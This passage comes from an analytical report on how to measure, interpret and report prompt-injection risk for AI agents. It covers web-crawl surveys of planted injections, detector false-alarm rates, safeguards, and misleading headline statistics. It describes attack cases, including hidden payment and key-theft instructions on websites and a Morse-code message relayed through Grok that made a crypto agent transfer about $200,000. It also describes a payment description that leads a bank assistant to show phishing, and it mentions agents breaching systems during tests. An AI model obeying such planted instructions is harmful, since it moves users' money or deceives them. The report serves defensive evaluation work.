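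A more resistant model can therefore reduce the number of attacks as well as their success rate. Attacks may also become more common even though the model hasn't changed, for example if a developer connects an assistant to its users' bank accounts. The share of uses that were attacked last year is then a poor guide to next year's share.

### Injections on live websites

In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint reported on prompt injections they had found on live websites. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold 2 to 3 billion pages, for phrases typical of prompt injections. Most matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection, so Google used Gemini to sort them and had people check the results. The remaining injections included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion of businesses and attempts to keep AI agents away.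 A few tried to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and Google thought most came from individual website authors who were experimenting or joking.

Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. The increase is hard to interpret without the underlying counts, since it could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The archive of public web pages that Google searched also omits most social media and any injections sent by email.

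In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes ten payloads that Forcepoint found on websites. One contained complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, and another asked for a secret key. Others were closer to jokes, such as one that told assistants to refuse questions about the page and write a poem about corn. Sewani suspects organised tooling because several sites used the same templates, but Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani's examples don't show that any agent followed the planted instructions.

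A later study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), searched about half of the October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 per million. This is a lower bound, because the search relied on known phrases and would miss unfamiliar wording, most other languages, and text a site shows only to AI agents.

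Adding two other sources brought the collection to 15,387 injections. Site operators had placed 78% of these on their own sites. Many were meant to protect content from automated copying or to expose bots. Only 13 were attempts to extract data. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, a 2026 study, found something similar on GitHub, where hidden text addressed to AI most often came from projects instructing their own agents.

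These counts allow a rough guess at the share of sessions attacked, which depends heavily on what counts as an attack. If an agent read 20 random pages per session, about one session in 6,000 would include any injection, and only about one in 7 million would include an attempt to extract data, assuming the same mix of purposes. Real agents don't choose pages at random, though. The scammers that Zscaler studied had pushed their sites up the search results, which would make agents more likely to find them.

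### Confirmed losses

There is much less evidence that these injections have harmed anyone. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a deployed ad checker. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that another company, Forever Security, found planted instructions for coding agents on a customer's computer but stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage.

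The clearest reported loss came in May 2026. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* reports that someone got the chatbot Grok to decode a message and pass it to Bankrbot, an agent that can move cryptocurrency. Bankrbot treated the message as an order and transferred tokens worth about $200,000. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте*, a Russian news article, reports that 80% of the money was returned. It also reports that Bankrbot used to ignore Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers did not carry that protection over to the latest version.

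Later that month, an attacker got into 14 wallets on the same platform. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* estimates the loss at $170,000 or more and attributes it to the same trust between Grok and Bankrbot. But one victim quoted in Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* thought the attacker had obtained the wallets' private keys some other way. Until the cause is known, this loss doesn't belong in a count of confirmed prompt injections.

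Prompt injections also don't account for all the harm that agents cause. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises a review of the third quarter of 2026 by OWASP, a software security organisation. The review highlights OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face, malware that spread through software packages, and a Claude agent that published a malicious package during a test. None of these began with instructions planted in a web page, so an estimate of expected harm from web injections would have left out all three.

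### The 5.3% in BrowseSafe++

The injections in *BrowseSafe++* come mostly from pages that a deployed browser agent read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. The agent's classifier flagged about 603,000 pages as suspicious. The researchers kept all of these and added up to 3,000 pages a day that matched typical phrases. After removing duplicates, they had 1,092,957 candidates.

Three models then judged each page twice. The researchers kept a page if at least four of the six votes were that it contained an operative injection, meaning an instruction meant to redirect an agent rather than, for example, one quoted in an article. This left 58,036 pages, or 5.3%. An injection could count as operative without succeeding, and few succeeded when the researchers replayed them unchanged.

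The 5.3% figure is the share of hostile pages among those that already looked suspicious, not among all web pages. Calculating the share among all pages the agent read would require the total number it read. Because duplicates were removed, a hostile page that 1,000 users visited may also count only once.

Readers could make the same mistake with other figures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that Ox Security found prompt injection or similar manipulation in 22% of flagged MCP servers, which are programs that connect agents to outside tools and data.

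| Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| 8 in a million (Khodayari and colleagues) | Pages in a public archive, counting only known phrases |
| 5.3% (BrowseSafe++) | Pages that a classifier or a phrase search had already picked out |
| 22% (Ox Security) | MCP servers that the company had already flagged |

The BrowseSafe++ figure is more than 6,000 times the archive figure, mainly because of how the researchers chose the pages. Neither figure measures the share of sessions that were attacked.

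### Why most alarms are false

Hostile pages are rare, which causes trouble for detectors. In tests on web pages in HTML, the detector that the BrowseSafe++ researchers trained caught about 98% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages. Suppose one page in 10,000 is hostile and the detector checks a million pages:

- 100 pages are hostile, and the detector flags 98 of them.
- 999,900 pages are clean, and the detector flags about 13,500 of them.

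Only 98 of roughly 13,600 alarms, or 0.7%, are correct. In the benchmark, where half of the pages contain an attack, nearly 99% of the same detector's alarms are correct. The detector is equally good in both settings, but ordinary use involves so many more clean pages than hostile ones that most alarms are false, even with a small error rate. At 8 hostile pages per million, only about one alarm in 1,700 would be correct.

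The data collection for BrowseSafe++ suggests that this happens in practice. At most about a tenth of the pages flagged by the agent's classifier held an operative injection, even if all 58,036 confirmed pages came from that classifier. The classifier may have been set to flag pages on weak evidence, which is reasonable if a second check follows.

If one page in 10,000 is hostile and a detector catches 98% of attacks, at least half of its alarms will be correct only if it wrongly flags no more than about one clean page in 10,000. The large models in the BrowseSafe++ tests wrongly flagged far more. GPT-6 Astra, used as a detector, flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4% to 5%, but missed about a fifth of the attacks on HTML pages.

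A second check helps a good deal. If another detector with the same error rates checked every flagged page, and its errors were independent of the first's, about 96 correct alarms and 182 false ones would remain, so about a third of the alarms would be correct. Real detectors probably do worse, because when one misclassifies a page, another is likely to as well.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the product does with them. Silently logging them does little harm. If the product blocks flagged pages, an agent that reads 20 clean pages for a task has about a 24% chance of being blocked from at least one. If it asks the user each time, people may learn to dismiss the warnings, including the correct ones.

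Recognising an attack also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it. BrowseSafe++ tested 15 models on tasks involving attacked pages, and separately tested whether they could detect injections on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had detected that injection in the other test. A detection rate therefore cannot replace a measured attack success rate in the expected-harm calculation.

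### From a model to a product

The calculation uses the rate at which attacks succeed against the product, but most tests measure the rate against the model. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) argues that the danger of an injection depends on the user's task and the system around the model as well as on the injected text. The way a product prepares a web page for the model also matters. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing real injections. The models obeyed the injection in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text and in 1.1% when they received the HTML. Unlike the plain text, the HTML shows that the injected text is hidden. But part of the difference arose because the HTML was too long for some models, which produced no usable answer.

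Permissions mainly affect how much is lost in each successful attack. An assistant that can only summarise pages cannot send anyone's money away, however often it is hijacked. A survey by the security company Menlo, cited by TechRadar, found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts. The same model, with the same attack success rate, could do far more damage to people who had given access to financial accounts. The Grok theft worked only because Grok's wallet had a membership token that allowed larger transfers.

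Limiting what an agent can do doesn't remove the danger of false answers. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (2026), Vissers and Van hamme of the security company Blue41 describe their test of the AI assistant at Bunq, a digital bank. An attacker could send a customer €0.02 with an instruction for the assistant in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant could show them a convincing phishing message. The assistant made no payment, so a limit on its payments would not have prevented this attack.

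A confirmation step multiplies the attack success rate by the chance that the user approves. If attacks get the agent to request a harmful payment 5% of the time, and users approve one in five of those requests, the attack success rate for the product is 1%. If the approval box leaves out important details, as with the browser agent that asked only whether it could click, users may approve nearly every request, and the rate would stay close to 5%. The company has to measure the approval rate with real users because it can't learn that rate by testing the model.

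Monitoring can stop an attack in progress or limit how many people it reaches. After an attacker got into 14 wallets, Bankr stopped all transactions, which may have protected other users but did not recover what had already been taken. Monitoring is most useful when the company can reverse the harmful action, as with a bank transfer that it holds for a day, and much less useful once a password or document has leaked.

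These protections can fail together, so multiplying their separate success rates may make a product look safer than it is. A forged message that deceives the model may also deceive the user who reads the model's description of it. Attacking the complete product and counting how many attempts end in harm gives a safer estimate. The company will have to repeat the test because prompt injection is not a problem that developers solve once, as Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*.

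### When the average matters and when the worst case does

The average success rate matters most for mass attacks, in which someone plants the same text on thousands of pages without knowing which agents will read it and earns a little from each success. Cutting that rate from 5% to 0.1% prevents 98% of the losses, even if some rare message would still work every time.

That holds only until attackers find the rare message and copy it. Copying is already common, since 54 templates account for 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected. Copying also means losses may come all at once. An expected 0.1 hijacks a year could mean one hijack every ten years, or 1,000 in a single day once every 10,000 years. The expected harm is the same, but a company might easily survive the first and not the second.

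A patient attacker with one valuable target sends only the best attack they have found. The average success rate of ordinary attacks therefore matters little to this target, who needs to know whether an attacker with a realistic budget can find any attack that works. The Bunq test shows how cheaply an attacker can reach one chosen person.

Suppose one company's payment agent can send up to $2 million, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a skilled attacker will target it this year. Suppose also, for illustration, that the attacker has a 34% chance of success, the rate the swarm of AI attackers reached against Gemini 4 Argon. The expected loss is 0.001 × 0.34 × $2 million, or $680, which is more than three times the $200 expected from all 10 million ordinary sessions with the more resistant assistant.

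A single average over all users would hide this. The company should do the calculation separately for groups of users that differ in value or in the attackers they face, and add the results. For its most valuable accounts, it should use the success rate of the strongest adaptive attack it can arrange.

The worst case also matters most for a jailbreak that would seriously help an attacker cause harm, because whoever finds it can share a working method with others.

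## Reporting the result without overstating or understating it

Suppose the company now tests its email assistant on 100 confidential documents in five categories, such as invoices, contracts and payroll files. A tester tries to steal each document 20 times, for a total of 2,000 attempts. Sixty attempts succeed, leaking 15 different documents, with at least one from each category. Four of those documents leak on the first attempt. The tester could truthfully publish any of these headlines.

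| Headline | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks succeed 3% of the time | 60 of 2,000 attempts | How often does one attempt work, averaged over all the documents? |
| One try steals 4% of documents | 4 of 100 documents | What does an attacker get who tries each document once? |
| Attackers steal 15% of documents | 15 of 100 documents | What does an attacker get who tries each document 20 times? |
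| Assistant fails in every category | 5 of 5 categories | Did any kind of document resist completely? |
| Assistant blocks 97% of attacks | 1,940 of 2,000 attempts | How often does one attempt fail? |

"Fails on 3% of attempts" and "blocks 97% of attempts" describe the same result, but the second sounds much better. "Blocks" also claims too much, because some attempts may have failed only because the assistant misunderstood the message. "Fails in every category" sounds worst, but it would be true even with only five successes, one in each category. The 15 documents could be three from each category, or 11 payroll files and one from each of the other four, so the tester should also publish the count for each category.

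If every document had a 3% chance of leaking on each attempt, about 46% of them would have leaked within 20 attempts. Only 15% did, so the weakness is concentrated in certain documents. Readers can work this out only if the report gives both the 3% and the 15%.

### Choices that make the risk look larger

Showing only attacks that worked can turn a low success rate into a very high one. About 3% of attempts succeeded in the 2025 Gray Swan contest. The abstract of *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports success rates near 100%, but for a benchmark the organisers built from the contest's data. The summary of a talk by Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, gives both a 100% attack success rate and a rate of one violation every 25 chats, or 4%. A reader who remembers only the 100% figure will think agents obey every attack.

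A missing baseline has a similar effect. Straiker (2026), a company that sells security for AI agents, announced that 36% of successful attacks on coding agents let the attacker run code on the developer's machine, and that 91% of successful attacks on workplace assistants and browser agents ended in silent data theft. These figures help readers judge what happens after an attack succeeds. But the announcement gives no overall success rate, and the 36% would be the same whether attacks worked once in 100 tries or 90 times in 100.

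Results measured with safeguards off are easy to mistake for results about a product. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported in a headline that attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. That matches a figure in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model. An older model, Opus 4.8, followed 31.5% of attacks in the Claude Cowork product with every safeguard off. With the strongest safeguards on, the rate was 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts. Anthropic says that Cowork never runs without safeguards, so no customer faced the 31.5% rate. That rate is still useful for judging how much depends on the safeguards.

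Easy goals also raise a failure rate. In the PIPETTE study, simple attacks had already broken all 40 test tasks. Help Net Security warned its readers about this, but its article opens by reporting that agents trained on the larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests. That count gives a gap of one task the same weight as a gap of eight.

People may keep quoting old results after the model has changed. VentureBeat, citing a February 2026 system card, reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through the screen succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14. The later card for Opus 5 also uses 14 scenarios for computer use, and attacks succeeded in only one of them within 200 attempts. The attacker may have changed between the two tests, but anyone who quotes the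 78.6% today should at least name the model and the month.

### Choices that make the risk look smaller

A developer that publishes only the success rate for single attempts can understate how often repeated attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100.

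Sometimes the published success rate describes a single attempt even though the attacker had many. In a post on its browser agent's defences, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5, against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment. That figure is the share of all the attacks the model encountered that succeeded, not the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If the successes all fell in one environment, the attacker failed in all the others. If they were spread evenly and attempts were independent, the attacker would have succeeded in about three quarters of the environments.

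Fixed attacks also give low success rates. Help Net Security reports that ready-made injections succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts, on average, against agents that the PIPETTE researchers had trained to resist them. Attackers that rewrote their injections for around 250 tries broke up to 10% of tasks. Part of that gap is due to task difficulty, since the rewriting attackers worked only on the 40 easy tasks.

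Testers can also lower a rate by excluding goals after seeing the results. If the company decides that five of the 15 leaked documents weren't really confidential, its headline figure drops from 15% to 10.5% (10 of 95). The decision may be right, but the company should apply the same check to the 85 documents that didn't leak, and publish both figures.

A relative reduction can make a weak system sound strong. Anthropic's coding test included probes, which inspect what an agent's tools return before the model acts on it. They cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 without extended thinking from 17.44% of attempts to 4.11%. Anthropic could have advertised this as a 76% reduction, but attacks still succeeded in 26 of 40 scenarios, down from 38. The card gives both the per-attempt rates and the scenario counts. According to VentureBeat, Google claimed stronger resistance to prompt injection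 in its launch materials for Gemini 3 without giving any number.

A system with a low average failure rate can still fail much more often in one scenario. Attacks on Opus 5 in the computer-use test succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times. All of these successes came in one of the 14 scenarios, where the rate was therefore about 7.5%. An attacker who targets that scenario and can try 200 times is almost certain to succeed.

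### Did 11% of agents survive a hostile document?

*AI Agents Fail Security Test* (Tech Times, 2026) said in its June headline that only 11% of agents survive a single hostile document. The review behind the headline, the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), did not attack any agents, although the headline sounds as if 89 out of 100 agents had obeyed such a document in a test.

Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* explains that an automated pipeline of AI systems collected evidence about each agent from public documents, such as the vendor's documentation and records of known flaws, and used it to calculate scores. People reviewed the results the pipeline flagged and approved the final list.

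*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) charts each agent by its exposure to attack, rated from 1 to 10, and the quality of its defences, rated from 0 to 15. The 11% are the agents that scored at least 5 for exposure and at least 7 for defences. Another 33% scored at least 7 for defences but below 5 for exposure, so 44% met the review's own standard for adequate defence. An agent could drop out of the 11% just by becoming less exposed to attack.

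The claim about a hostile document comes from a separate finding. The review reports that 98% of the agents can read private data, take in untrusted content and send something out, a combination known as the lethal trifecta. Neelou and colleagues infer from this that one hostile document can compromise almost any agent. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reported the two findings separately in its text. Tech Times, which drew on that article, merged them in its headline, although its text correctly says that the review scored the agents. The merged claim doesn't fit the review's numbers. Since 11% and 98% add up to 109%, at least nine in every 11 supposed survivors have the combination that is said to make an agent vulnerable to one document.

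Adversa AI exaggerated its own result in its press release, *AIRQ* (2026), which claims that 98% of agents "ship critically vulnerable" because they have the trifecta. Under the scoring rules, the trifecta guarantees only a minimum exposure score of 4.8, which the framework labels medium risk, while critical risk starts at 7. The rules also count the trifecta as present no matter how well the agent is protected.

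Low defence scores partly reflect missing documentation, because a control scores at most 1 out of 3 if the vendor has not documented it in technical detail and nobody outside has tested it. The combined AIRQ score is even less like a failure rate. For an agent with a defence score of exactly 7, it equals the amount of damage the agent could do if hijacked. Higher AIRQ scores count as better, so of two equally defended agents, the one that could do more damage gets the better score. The designers intend this because they want to reward capability that comes with matching defences, but it would badly mislead someone who took the score as a measure of safety.

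AIRQ is more useful as a list of questions for suppliers, such as whether an agent runs tools and whether it runs them in a sandbox. An accurate headline would have been "Review of public documents rates 11 of 100 agents as both widely exposed and well defended."

### A benchmark that advertises its success rates

*FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, tested models on realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, with added attacks based on ones the company's researchers had found in real products. The attacks included attempts to steal data and install ransomware. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 91.4% against Grok 4.5.

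PromptArmor presents high attack success rates as a merit and claims to lead on models from every provider. Strong attacks are useful because a benchmark cannot distinguish between models if every attack fails. But the success rate then depends partly on how hard the company looked for attacks that work, and a higher rate does not make the benchmark a better guide to how often companies will be hacked. The claim to lead also depends on the attacker's budget. Google's swarm of AI attackers reached a 34% success rate against Argon, though with a far larger budget and mostly harmless goals.

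The company also reports that attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases. This is the average over the 21 models in the original test, and it leaves out Gemini 4 Carbon, which did best. Adding a few weak models would raise the average without making any company less safe, so a buyer should look up the result for the model they plan to use.

A note on the leaderboard reads "k=5" but does not define k. PromptArmor may have run each case five times and averaged the results, or counted a case if any of five attempts succeeded. Under the second rule, the 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol would correspond to about 8% per attempt if all cases were equally difficult.

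The percentages are all consistent with 210 results per model. If these are 210 separate cases, the published margins of error are about right. If they are 42 cases run five times each, the margins are probably too narrow. Either way, the difference between Carbon (about 5 successful attacks) and Argon (about 9) could easily be chance. The gap between Opus 5 (10.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (33.3%) is much less likely to be chance. The Opus 5 card, using different attacks from Gray Swan, also found Opus 5 more resistant, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

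### One system card and two opposite headlines

VentureBeat's 31% and The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* come from the same browser test. The headline is based on the result for the newer model, Opus 5, with the strongest safeguards, where attacks succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios. The table shows the results of the card's three tests of Opus 5 with extended thinking on.

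| Test | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Gray Swan's automated attacker, tuned on earlier models | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | The same program, tuned directly on the test cases | 200 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browser use | Attacks by professional red-teamers | 10 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

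Anthropic reports this result well in several respects. It gives rates for both attempts and scenarios, with and without safeguards, and names the type of attacker. It also reports that another of its models, Sonnet 5, beat Opus 5 in two of the three tests without safeguards.

Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% of similar scenarios. The attackers had only ten attempts at each scenario, compared with 200 in the other tests, and the card does not specify whether they could revise their attacks against the safeguards or only against the model. Those safeguards, called auto mode, combine the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Cowork users who leave auto mode off have only the probes, and the card gives no browser result for that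 setting.

The coding attacker learned its methods on earlier models, so an attacker tuned on Opus 5 itself might do better. An attack success rate of zero can also go out of date quickly. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. In the later card, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 38 of 40 coding scenarios with thinking off and no safeguards. Either the newer model was weaker or the attacker had improved.

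Counting scenarios instead of attempts can change whether a safeguard seems to work. With probes on, the success rate against Mythos 5 in the coding test fell from 0.45% to 0.41% of attempts, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. With so few successes, both changes may be noise.

### Who benefits from which number

High failure rates help security vendors sell protection. Adversa AI, which led the AIRQ project and calls it independent, sells testing and runtime protection for agents. Straiker's announcement ends with an offer of a free risk assessment. These interests are a reason to check what each percentage is a share of, though they don't make the figures false.

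Developers benefit from low failure rates and can choose which tests and settings to publish. They also have a reason to publish nothing, because published rates can lead to bad headlines, as Anthropic's detailed card did with one about hijacked browsers. Customers and journalists can weaken this incentive by treating a missing rate as a worse sign than a moderate one. Google has since published failure rates for Gemini 4 Argon, including the unflattering 34%.

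Many researchers have no product to sell, but they need publishable results. A paper about a new attack looks better when the attack success rate is high, and a paper about a new defence looks better when it is low. Most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* had attack success rates near zero until other researchers tested them. Choosing the main measure before the test and publishing the log afterwards limits all of these temptations.

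### A vivid case beside a statistic

In 1980, Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett studied how people generalise from a single striking case. In one experiment, participants watched an interview with a supposed prison guard who seemed either humane or brutal. The researchers told some participants that he was typical of guards and others that he was very unusual. The interview changed participants' opinions of guards in general, and being told that he was unusual made little difference.

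This suggests that a line of small print saying "rare" will do little to correct the impression left by a recording of a hijacked assistant. But the comparison is imperfect, because one brutal guard is poor evidence about other guards, while one genuine exploit does disprove a claim that a system cannot fail. A viewer who changes their mind about the system may therefore be right to. Engineers and officials also know more about their subject than the participants knew about prisons, but they may still act before they know how often the attack succeeds. The US government, for example, restricted Fable 5 after a demonstration with no published success rate.

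### A reporting template

A report should put the demonstration and the rate next to each other, so that people don't quote one without the other. For the invented log, it could say, "The recording shows one of 60 successful attempts out of 2,000, and those 60 together leaked 15 of 100 documents." The full report needs a little more detail. In the last column, any details that aren't in the log are also invented.

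| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | What happened, and which run it was | The assistant emailed a payroll file to an outside address on the 7th of 20 attempts |
| Rate for that goal | How often the same thing happened again | This file leaked in 3 of 20 attempts |
| Overall rate | Raw counts of attempts and goals, with the uncertainty | 60 of 2,000 attempts; 15 of 100 documents within 20 attempts (95% interval 9% to 23%); 4 of 100 on the first |
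| Effort | Attempts, working time, and whether the attacker adapted | 20 attempts per document with fixed messages, which took one person two days to write |
| Conditions | Version, date, settings, safeguards and judge | The October version with default settings and all filters on; a script checked the outbox |
| Severity | What the attacker gains beyond what they could get anyway, and who must approve it | Staff salaries that are not available elsewhere; the user approves nothing |
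| Left untested | Attackers, goals and settings outside the test | Attackers who revise their messages; assistants with access to payments |
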